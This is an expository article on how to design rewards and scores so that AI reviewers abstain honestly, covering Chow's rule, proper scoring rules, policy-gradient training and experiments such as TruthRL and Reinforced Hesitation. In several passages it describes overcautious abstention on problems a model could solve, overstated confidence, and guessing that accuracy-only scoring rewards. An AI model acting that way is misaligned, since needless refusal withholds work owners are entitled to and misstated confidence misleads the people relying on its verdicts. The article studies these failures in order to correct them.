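# Reward and scoring design for honest abstention by AI reviewers

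## When a reviewer should abstain, and how a score can reward it

An AI reviewer is an AI model that judges whether a piece of work, such as a code change, a report or a proof, is acceptable. The owner is the person who relies on the reviewer's verdicts and bears the consequences when one is wrong. A reviewer can also abstain, which means it gives no verdict and passes the item to the owner. The main drawback of abstaining is that it takes up the owner's time, so a reviewer that abstains on everything saves no work. But if it never abstains, some of its verdicts will be little better than guesses.

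The goal is to score and train the reviewer so that it abstains exactly when its chance of being right is too low for the stakes. Designers can do this in three ways. They can give abstention its own score in the training reward. They can require the model to state a probability with every verdict, score that probability, and apply a cut-off outside the model. Or they can leave training unchanged and set the cut-off from audits, which are checks by a person or a trusted test that reveal whether a verdict was right. All three rely on the same decision theory, most of which predates language models.

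An AI code reviewer at a software company, for example, might read a proposed change to a program and approve, reject or escalate it. An approved change goes into the product, a rejected one goes back to its author, and an escalated one goes to an engineer to read. Only escalation counts as abstaining. Much of the literature calls abstention "rejection" and speaks of a "reject option", but when the code reviewer rejects a change, it is judging the change unacceptable.

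### Chow's rule with equal error costs

The rule for when to abstain comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied characters corrupted by bad printing or electrical noise. He set a weight in advance for each kind of error, each abstention and each correct reading, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit the cost-based model of abstention to his 1970 paper on the same subject.

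Suppose that a wrong approval and a wrong rejection each carry a loss of 1, a correct verdict carries none, and an escalation carries a loss of c whether the change is good or bad. Let p be the probability that the verdict the reviewer thinks more likely is right. Giving that verdict has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is lower than the loss from escalating when p is greater than 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) states the same rule for any number of possible answers: give the most probable answer if its probability is above 1 − c, and otherwise abstain. With only two verdicts, and q as the probability that the change is acceptable, the reviewer approves when q is above 1 − c, rejects when q is below c, and otherwise escalates. If the penalty for escalating is a fifth of the penalty for an error (c =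 0.2), the cut-offs are 0.8 and 0.2.

The penalty c must be below 0.5 for abstention ever to improve a reviewer's expected score. With two possible verdicts, the more likely one has at least an even chance of being right, so its average penalty is never more than 0.5.

The penalty for abstaining can vary by item. An engineer may need two minutes to review a one-line change and an afternoon to review a thousand-line one. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses a penalty c(x) that depends on the item x, so the threshold for abstaining also depends on the item. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives the most general form of the rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering, under any measure of loss, is at least the penalty for abstaining.

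### Unequal error costs

In most reviewing the two errors differ. Let a wrong approval cost 10, because a fault reaches customers, and a wrong rejection 2, because an author has to argue for sound work. An escalation costs 1. The expected costs on a change with probability q of being acceptable are:

- approve: 10 × (1 − q)
- reject: 2 × q
- escalate: 1

To minimize expected loss, the reviewer should approve when q is above 0.9, reject when q is below 0.5, and escalate in between. A change with q = 0.6 is more likely good than bad, but approving it has an expected loss of 4, compared with 1.2 for rejecting it and 1 for escalating it. At q = 0.45, rejecting has an expected loss of 0.9, so the reviewer should reject even though it has only a 55% chance of being right. The reviewer therefore needs more than a 90% chance of being right to approve, but only more than 50% to reject. *What are the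 Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) derives this two-threshold form for general losses, and its formulas give the same two thresholds.

The band between the thresholds narrows as the penalty for escalating rises. Let a be the penalty for a wrong approval, b the penalty for a wrong rejection and e the penalty for an escalation. The reviewer rejects below e/b and approves above 1 − e/a. The band exists only if e/b is less than 1 − e/a, which rearranges to e < ab/(a + b). In the example, e must be below 20/12, or about 1.67.

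| Cost of an escalation | Reject below | Approve above | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.67 or more | 0.83 | 0.83 | none |

The limit is also the highest average cost of a verdict, provided the reviewer always picks the less costly one. At q = 0.83, approving and rejecting both cost 1.67 on average, and at any other q one of them costs less. If each escalation to an engineer costs more than 1.67, the owner should tell the reviewer to decide every case, with a single cut-off at q = 0.83.

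Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, obtained the same limit for the case in which a human expert's time costs the same whether the item is good or bad. (He calls the limit the harmonic mean of the two error costs, but it is half that mean.) He also allowed the cost of abstaining to differ between good and bad items. For example, escalating a good change may cost more because it delays a release, while escalating a bad one costs only reading time. Abstaining can then be the best choice as long as the cost of escalating a good change divided by 2, plus the cost of escalating a bad one divided by 10, is less than 1.

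The abstention cost is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. Hu observes that the cost of an error may follow from the application, while the cost of abstaining is generally unknown. In Pietraszek's simulations, the abstention cost he chose had a large effect on how many items his classifiers abstained on. He proposed capping the share of items on which the classifier may abstain instead. If a hundred changes arrive each day and the engineers can read fifteen, the cap is 15%, and the best classifier is the one with the lowest error cost among those that stay within the cap. This may be easier to apply for an owner who knows how much the team can review but not what an hour of its time costs. However, the cap stays at fifteen even on a day when forty changes are doubtful, and the reviewer then has to guess on the other twenty-five.

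### From costs to rewards

Training and evaluation usually work with points to earn, so the costs have to become rewards. Let a correct verdict earn 1, a wrong verdict lose λ (lambda, the penalty), and an abstention earn r. A reward with these three values is a ternary reward. A verdict with probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is more than r exactly when

p > (r + λ) / (1 + λ).

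The right-hand side is the threshold, t, and the formula is Chow's rule again. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) relate Chow's threshold to the ratio (cost of abstaining − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer). If abstaining costs −r, a correct answer −1 and an error λ, the ratio is (1 − r)/(1 + λ), and t is one minus that.

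When abstention earns nothing, a penalty of λ gives a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. An owner who wants a threshold of t should set the penalty to t/(1 − t).

The simplest way to convert the code reviewer's costs into scores is to subtract each one from the cost of an escalation, which is 1. A correct verdict costs nothing, so it earns 1, and an escalation earns 0. A wrong approval earns 1 − 10 = −9, and a wrong rejection earns 1 − 2 = −1. Penalties of 9 and 1 give the correct confidence thresholds, 0.9 for approval and 0.5 for rejection. An easy mistake is to use the costs themselves as penalties. With abstention at zero, penalties of 10 and 2 raise the thresholds to 0.91 and 0.67, so the reviewer would escalate many changes that it should reject. A single penalty for both errors cannot match the owner's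 costs either. A penalty of 9, for example, would require 90% certainty for a rejection, which should need only 50%.

The best choice depends only on the ratios of the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward, or doubling all of them, leaves the thresholds unchanged. Rewarding abstention can therefore produce the same threshold as a larger penalty for errors. For example, λ = 3 with r = 0 and λ = 1 with r = 0.5 both give 0.75. A reviewer with two verdicts and the same penalty on both will never abstain if t is 0.5 or lower, so with r = 0 the penalty has to exceed 1 to affect abstention.

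### Why an accuracy score rewards guessing

The most common score gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. In the formula, λ and r are zero, so the threshold is also zero. A verdict with any chance of being right therefore earns more on average than an abstention.

Suppose the code reviewer is certain and correct on 70 changes out of 100, and each of the other 30 has a 60% chance of being acceptable. If it escalates those 30, it scores 70 points and the owner's cost is 30. If it approves them, on average 18 approvals are right and 12 are wrong, so it scores 88 points and the owner's cost is 120, at 10 per wrong approval. Approving the 30 raises the score by about a quarter but quadruples the owner's cost.

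Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. They compare a model that always signals its uncertainty correctly with one that is identical except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. The guessing model scores higher on most current benchmarks, so developers who optimize for benchmarks select for guessing. In the paper's opening example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks, for instance by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself.

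### Stated probabilities and proper scoring rules

Using Chow's rule requires knowing p. One way to get it is to ask the reviewer for a confidence report, which states the probability that each verdict is right. The report is useful if the reviewer is calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the verdicts that a calibrated reviewer gives with 80% confidence are right.

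Errors in a reviewer's probabilities can raise the owner's costs. If a reviewer states a 0.95 probability that each change is acceptable when only 80% of them are, it will approve them at an average cost of 2 each, when escalating would have cost 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (Sousa and Cardoso, 2018) adds that estimating a probability is harder than telling two classes apart.

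A reviewer needs more than calibration to judge when to abstain. If 80% of its verdicts are right and it states 0.8 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports do not separate safe verdicts from doubtful ones. Every verdict passes a threshold of 0.75, and none passes a threshold of 0.9. The reviewer lacks what forecasters call sharpness, which means giving probabilities close to 0 or 1 when the evidence allows it.

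A scoring rule gives a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. In a set of slides, Gneiting gives the example of a company that buys forecasts. The company expects the forecaster's best assessment, but can count on getting it only if honesty gives the forecaster the lowest expected penalty. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general description of such rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and researchers developed them during the 1970s for use in meteorology, economics and psychology.

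The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. We can compare two reports from a reviewer whose probability of being right is 0.7.

- It states 0.7. The penalty is 0.09 if the verdict is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
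- It states 0.9. The penalty is 0.01 if the verdict is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

The exaggeration adds 0.04 to the expected penalty, which is the square of the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. In general, a reviewer who believes p and reports s has an expected penalty of p(1 − p) + (s − p)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when s equals p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

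Some rules that look reasonable fail this test. Suppose a reviewer states its confidence s and earns s points if it is right and 1 − s if it is wrong. If it believes it has a 0.7 chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.58 points on average, while stating 1 earns 0.70. Under this rule, a reviewer does best by claiming certainty whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

The ternary reward also counts as a scoring rule if a program turns the stated probability into a decision. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.95. Reports of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 all lead to a verdict and earn the same reward. No report earns more than the honest one, but others can earn as much, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use the same fact to build a classifier that learns which side of the thresholds p lies on without estimating p. If the owner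 later weighs errors differently, the threshold changes, and a reviewer trained on the old one may need retraining, whereas a calibrated probability works with any threshold. Some designers combine the two ideas by adding an option to abstain to the scoring rule.

### Honest abstention

A reviewer abstains honestly if it abstains exactly when its own estimate of its probability of being right is below the threshold implied by the penalties for errors and abstentions. A reviewer can be accurate, or abstain often, without meeting this condition.

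How often a reviewer abstains is usually measured by coverage, the share of items on which it gives a verdict. The 2019 conference paper *On discriminative learning of prediction uncertainty* pairs coverage with selective risk, the expected loss from errors on the items the classifier chooses to classify. A reviewer can usually lower its selective risk by lowering its coverage, so either figure means little without the other.

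Neither figure settles whether a reviewer abstains honestly. Consider three code reviewers, each with a threshold of 0.9 for every verdict.

- One gives a verdict on every change and is right on 95% of them. On a tenth of the changes its probability of being right is only 0.5, and it should have escalated those. It is accurate and does not abstain honestly.
- Another has a 60% chance of being right on every change, and escalates all of them. It abstains honestly and is of no use to the owner.
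- A third escalates three changes in ten, which is the correct number, but picks them by length. Its coverage is right and its abstentions are not honest, because they do not depend on its chance of being right.

The definition uses the reviewer's own probability, so a badly calibrated reviewer can abstain honestly and still serve the owner badly, like the one above that states 0.95 and is right 80% of the time. The owner needs a reviewer that acts on its probabilities and whose probabilities match how often it is right. Better scoring can help with both, but it cannot give the reviewer knowledge it lacks. If the reviewer cannot tell good changes from bad ones from the evidence it has, the correct result is low coverage.

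### How training uses a score

A score affects a model's behaviour only through a training method, which for rewards of this kind is usually a policy gradient.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and so to every complete output. Researchers call a model in this role a policy. In policy-gradient training, the model writes an output for an item, such as reasoning that ends in "approve", "reject" or "escalate", and a program computes the reward. The training step then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable. The step follows the average of R × ∇ log π(y|x), where R is the reward, π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to output y on item x, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction of adjustment that raises that probability fastest. This method doesn't require anyone to write an example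 answer, and it doesn't differentiate the reward, so the reward can jump from 1 to −9.

Single rewards are noisy, so training methods subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, and use the difference, called the advantage. Training then makes outputs that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the average reward of a group of outputs on the same item as its baseline. If the model writes eight reviews of one change, GRPO calculates each review's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that review's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the change is unacceptable, and five reviews reject it (+1 each), two escalate it (0 each) and one approves it (−9), the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 3.24.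 Each rejection gets an advantage of +0.46, each escalation +0.15 and the approval −2.62. The escalations become more likely here because the approval's −9 pulls the average below zero. Without the approval, they would fall below the average and become less likely. If all eight reviews earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The reward on a single change depends on whether that change is actually acceptable, not on the reviewer's estimate of the probability that it is. Rejecting an unacceptable change always earns more than escalating it. Escalating can earn more only on average, across many changes that look alike to the reviewer but include both good and bad ones. A model that trains repeatedly on a small set of changes can memorize the correct verdicts, and escalating any of those changes then earns less than giving the verdict.

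Most training set-ups also include a KL anchor, which subtracts from the reward β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and its starting model. The divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets the anchor's strength. The anchor is meant to stop the model from drifting into strange outputs that happen to score well, but it also preserves the starting model's tendency to abstain. With unnormalized rewards, the best policy under the anchor multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(expected reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

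For example, a reviewer might start out escalating 1% of the changes on which a verdict earns −0.2 on average and an escalation earns 0. It should escalate all of them. The best policy under the anchor escalates about 7% with β = 0.1 and practically all with β = 0.01. Doubling every reward leaves Chow's threshold unchanged, but under an anchor it has the same effect as halving β, so the size of the rewards matters as well as their proportions.

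## Pricing abstention inside the training reward

A code reviewer can learn when to escalate from rewards, just as it learns when to approve or reject. Designers who take this approach give abstention a fixed reward and leave the rest to training. They argue that if the rewards match how good or bad each outcome is for the owner, the reviewer with the highest expected reward also serves the owner best and follows Chow's rule. They don't have to extract a probability from the model or choose a cut-off afterwards. The model can also learn to give up partway through its reasoning, before it works out an answer that it would have to withhold.

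### Kalai and colleagues' proposal

Accuracy scores reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of them, SWE-bench, counts a software patch as correct only if it passes a set of tests.

Their remedy is to write a threshold t into each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). They suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

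Stating the threshold lets a single model do well at every setting. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often scores best under a high penalty but loses to one that answers more often under a low penalty. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioral calibration for a model that answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Evaluators can test for this by comparing error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence estimate.

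Kalai and colleagues propose changing tests, not training rewards. Ideally, they would base the penalty for an error on the harm it causes, but they consider this impractical for a benchmark because harm depends on the application and the users. The owner of a code reviewer has only one application, so they can estimate the harm more easily. Other researchers have since added the penalty to the training reward.

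### TruthRL and its threshold of 0.5

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on factual questions with a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared this with a binary reward that also gives abstentions −1. Both versions used GRPO, which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same question. If a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, the binary reward scores them equally and the model learns nothing from them. The ternary reward puts the abstention above the group's average, so training makes abstention more likely.

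The binary reward soon reduced abstention almost to zero. Under the ternary reward, abstention became more common in groups with no correct answer and less common in groups with at least one. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents on CRAG, a set of factual questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
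| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Per 100 questions, the model trained with the ternary reward gave about 4 fewer correct answers and 20 fewer wrong ones than the model trained with the binary reward. Wei and colleagues' main measure is truthfulness, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. It was 5.3% before training, 20.8% after training with the binary reward, and 37.2% after training with the ternary reward. Truthfulness equals the average ternary reward, so the comparison favours the model trained on that reward.

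A more direct method is to tell the model which questions to abstain on. Wei and colleagues tested a version called R-Tuning, which relabels a training question as "I don't know" if the model fails it in all 256 attempts. They compared R-Tuning with the ternary reward on Qwen2.5 7B without retrieved documents. Averaged over four sets of questions, the ternary reward produced almost twice as many correct answers as R-Tuning (18.6% against 9.8%) and a similar number of wrong ones (12.9% against 11.3%).

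TruthRL's penalty of 1 fixes the threshold at 0.5 however costly errors are to the owner, as Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR*. A threshold of 0.5 is useful for open questions, where the model's best guess may have a 10% chance of being right. But it never gives a reviewer with only two verdicts a reason to escalate, so the owner of one needs a higher penalty. (Pan and colleagues instead adjust the incentive to abstain according to how often the model succeeds on each question.)

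### Reinforced Hesitation

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) introduce Reinforced Hesitation, which keeps the reward for "I don't know" at 0 and lets the designer choose the penalty λ for a wrong answer.

They first tested whether stating the penalty in the prompt would be enough. They told eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the models abstained, although they got between 6% and 36% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong on 6% of questions averages about −5 points per question, while abstaining on every question would score 0. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions, some models did respond to the penalty. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100. Newer models may respond more strongly.

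The main experiment used Knights & Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from their statements. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven characters, about a third of them hard. They trained a separate model for each penalty and switched off the KL anchor, the reward term that would have kept the models close to their starting behaviour.

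- With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and gave wrong answers to about 15% of puzzles.
- With λ = 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones.
- With λ = 10, wrong answers fell below 1%. Abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around training step 80, then dropped to 10% by step 300. On hard puzzles it stayed above 95%.
- With λ = 20, the model abstained on everything.

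(The figure of 2% is slightly generous. Elsewhere the paper reports that the λ = 1 model solved 77.5% of puzzles and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves 3%.)

The recovery at λ = 10 is the best evidence that the models were learning where to abstain. The model had stopped answering easy puzzles but could still solve them, and it started answering again when doing so raised its reward. The λ = 20 model did not recover, although answering some puzzles would have earned a higher reward. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while a model that always abstains averages 0. Training can get stuck at universal abstention, which left the λ = 20 model with a much worse policy than the same small model could have learned.

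The length limit probably also caused some of the abstention on hard puzzles. A response could have at most 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text), and one that ran over the limit or broke the required format lost 1.5λ, more than a wrong answer did. Before training, about 90% of responses to hard puzzles hit the limit. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 of the trained models' abstentions and found that the models gave time or effort as the reason in 59% of them and reported a logical impasse in only 14%. An owner may want a reviewer with a fixed token limit to abstain in such cases, but the same reviewer might abstain less if it had more room to reason.

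### Results in mathematics and medicine

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34.4%. Accuracy on the problems the model answered rose from 88.6% to 95.8%. The researchers used the same 2,538 problems to choose the best version of each model, so these figures may slightly overstate the models' performance.

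The last step, raising the penalty from 5 to 10, lost 19 correct answers per 100 problems and avoided 2.5 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if one error harms the owner more than losing about eight correct answers.

To check whether the models abstained on the right problems, Mohamadi and colleagues measured how well the λ = 0 model, which almost always answers, did on the problems the other models tended to skip. The λ = 1 model abstained at least half the time on 154 problems. The λ = 0 model's average accuracy on these was 33.6%, compared with 88.5% on all problems. The λ = 10 model abstained at least half the time on 878 problems, where the λ = 0 model's average accuracy was 75.2%. Both averages are below the thresholds implied by the penalties, which are 50% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 10.

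However, an average can hide needless abstentions. The paper lists three Knights & Knaves puzzles that the λ = 0 model solved at least 98% of the time. The λ = 10 model abstained on 69–78% of its attempts, although it was right whenever it answered. Those abstentions were not honest by Chow's rule, because the model's chance of being right was above the threshold.

The third test used medical multiple-choice questions, which depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B answered almost every question at a penalty of 0 and got half of them right. At a penalty of 5, it answered only 7% and got 87% of those right. At a penalty of 10, it abstained on 99.6%. Near-total abstention is easier to defend here than on the puzzles, because the threshold at that penalty was 91% and none of the models trained with lower penalties reached that accuracy on the questions they answered. The results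 were similar on MedQA, a set of longer clinical questions that the models had not trained on.

### Training penalties and the owner's costs

If the training penalty works as intended, each model should outscore the others at the error penalty it was trained with. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by scoring every model at every penalty. On the puzzles, the λ = 0 model had the highest score when errors carried no penalty, at 0.84 points per puzzle, but fell to −2.36 when the penalty was 20 per error. The MATH results were closer. The best score in each column is in bold.

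| Training penalty | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 2 | Errors cost 5 | Errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.890** | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| 1 | 0.883 | **0.818** | **0.753** | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | **0.571** | 0.273 |
| 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | **0.392** |

The model trained with the matching error penalty won at three of the five penalties and lost by at most 0.01 at the other two, so an owner needs only a rough estimate of the right penalty. Setting it much too low or much too high lowers the score substantially. A model trained with no penalty does worse than one that always abstains when the actual penalty is 10, and the model trained with λ = 10 loses a quarter of the available score when the actual penalty is 1.

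Training one model per penalty is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also tried a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt. During training they drew the penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. A model whose behavior doesn't depend on the stated penalty has the same expected reward as it would under the average penalty, and training seems to have ended up close to that easy solution.

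Separate models do allow a cascade, in which the most cautious model answers first and any problem it abstains on goes to the next most cautious model. On MATH, a cascade from λ = 10 down to λ = 0 solved 90.0% of problems with an average of 1.58 model calls per problem. A majority vote over 16 answers from the λ = 0 model solved 91.1%.

For an owner who penalizes errors heavily, the cascade defeats the purpose of the cautious model. The cascade answers 10.0% of problems incorrectly, so its average score is below zero if each error subtracts 10 points, while the λ = 10 model alone scores about 0.35. Asking the same model again after it abstains has a similar effect. On the puzzles, up to 64 attempts by the λ = 1 model turned 19 abstentions per 100 puzzles into 15 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. This raises the score at a threshold of 50% but lowers it at 90%.

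### Comparison with thresholded confidence

The main alternative to priced abstention is to have the model report its confidence and to withhold answers below a cut-off. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on MATH with RLCR, a method that rewards correct answers and scores the stated confidence with a Brier-style rule. They then withheld every answer whose confidence was below λ/(1 + λ). The last column of the table gives the lead of the model trained with priced abstention over this one, in points per 100 problems.

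| Penalty | Cut-off | Priced models: correct / wrong / abstained (%) | RLCR with cut-off: correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | 88.7 / 11.3 / 0.0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2 | +4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3 | +4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7 | +18.6 |

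The models trained with the ternary reward outperformed the confidence models at every penalty above zero, with the largest gap at 10. In theory, the two methods should tie if both models would give the same answers and the stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, because the cut-off then produces exactly the decisions that the ternary reward favours. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of real training. A confidence model has to estimate a probability accurately over its whole range, while a model trained with the ternary reward only has to learn whether that probability is above or below one threshold. They cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should not solve a more general problem as a step towards solving a narrower one.

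Part of the gap comes from the choice of cut-off. The RLCR model behaved almost identically at 0.67 and 0.83, then abstained on another 41% of problems at 0.91, so its stated confidences were probably bunched between 0.83 and 0.91. If the owner had kept the cut-off at 0.83 when the penalty for an error was 10, the RLCR model would have scored about 23 points per 100 problems instead of 17, and the priced model's lead would have been about 12 points. An owner with some labelled problems could have found the better cut-off without retraining. The comparison is also between five training runs and one. It supports pricing abstention when the penalty for errors is high and the owner knows it in advance, but it comes from one model on one set of problems.

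### Abstaining during reasoning

A reviewer that reasons at length could stop as soon as success looks unlikely. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, work out when it should stop. They add an abstain token to the model's vocabulary, and producing it ends the response. Abstaining earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1, a correct final answer earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0. With no penalty for errors (λ = 0), the threshold formula (r + λ)/(1 + λ) gives t = r.

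At each token, the model can compare r with the value of continuing, which is the expected final reward given the text so far. The exact comparison is circular because this value depends on when the model will abstain later. Davidov and colleagues avoid this by using the value for a model that never abstains. Since an answer earns either 1 or 0, that value is the probability that the finished answer will be right. Under their rule, the model stops when this probability falls below r.

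They prove that a model following this rule earns at least as much on average as one that always finishes or one that decides before it starts reasoning. Both proofs assume that the model knows the value exactly. The rule can still stop too early, because it doesn't account for what the model could learn before deciding. Suppose r is 0.75 and a code reviewer has a 0.7 chance of reaching the right verdict. Reading one more function will change that chance to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability. Under the rule, the reviewer stops now and earns 0.75. Reading the function first, and abstaining only if the chance drops to 0.5, earns an average of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.825. In the proofs, the comparison with a rule that waits until a fixed point includes a term for this loss.

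In the experiments, Davidov and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the chance of success from a language model's internal activations, and a program stopped the model when the estimate fell below a cut-off. They did not train the language models themselves to produce the abstain token. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, Phi-3 solved 16% without abstaining. When it abstained on 90% of problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided before reasoning or after a fixed 100 tokens.

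These results show that useful evidence about success appears while the model reasons, but not that a training reward can teach a model to use it. Mohamadi and colleagues' examples come closer to showing that. On one puzzle, the λ = 0 model wrote that it was stuck and then gave a wrong answer, while the λ = 1 model wrote that it was taking too long and abstained.

### Limits of the approach

Mohamadi and colleagues concede that a separate model for each penalty still outperforms a single adjustable one, so a new penalty can require another training run. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, training took 21 to 33 hours on a single graphics processor for each penalty, and a larger reviewer would need far more. The code reviewer also needs different penalties for different kinds of error, which none of these experiments used.

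The reward also requires answers that a program can check, which Mohamadi and colleagues name as a limitation of their work. Their exact checking was imperfect even in mathematics. Depending on the penalty, between 10% and 21% of the MATH answers it marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation.

High penalties for wrong verdicts magnify the effect of the checker's mistakes. Suppose the penalty is 9 and the checker marks one correct verdict in ten as wrong. A code reviewer that is certain and always right then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as it would earn by escalating everything. With a slightly worse checker, the reviewer would learn to escalate even the changes it is sure about.

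## Scoring a compulsory confidence report and applying the threshold afterwards

The second approach leaves the penalty for abstaining out of training, so the owner can change it later without training a new model. The code reviewer approves or rejects every change and states the probability that its verdict is right. During training, a proper scoring rule grades this stated probability. After deployment, a program sends a change to an engineer if the probability falls below a threshold based on the owner's costs.

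### One model for every price

Suppose the reviewer approves a change with a confidence of 0.88. The owner's costs are still 10 for a wrong approval, 2 for a wrong rejection and 1 for an escalation, so approval needs a confidence above 0.9 and the program escalates the change. The owner can adjust these costs without altering the model. If half the engineers are on holiday and an escalation costs 1.5, the cut-off drops to 0.85 and the program approves the same change. If the next release goes to hospitals and a wrong approval costs 50 (with escalations back at 1), the cut-off rises to 0.98.

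The program should work from the probability that the change is acceptable, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections carry different penalties. An approval with a confidence of 0.7 means a probability of 0.7, and a rejection with a confidence of 0.7 means 0.3. If the penalty for escalating is 1.5, a change with a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 3 if approved, 1.5 if escalated and 1.4 if rejected. The program should therefore turn an approval with a confidence of 0.7 into a rejection, which a simple cut-off on confidence would not do.

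*U-Calibration* (2023) studies the general case, in which the forecaster does not know how the person using the forecasts weighs different errors. According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), a user who acts on calibrated forecasts never does worse in total than one who knows only the base rate, however the user weighs those errors. If 80% of changes are acceptable, an owner with a calibrated reviewer does at least as well as one who treats every change as 80% likely to be acceptable. This guarantee is weak, because a reviewer that states 0.8 every time also meets it.

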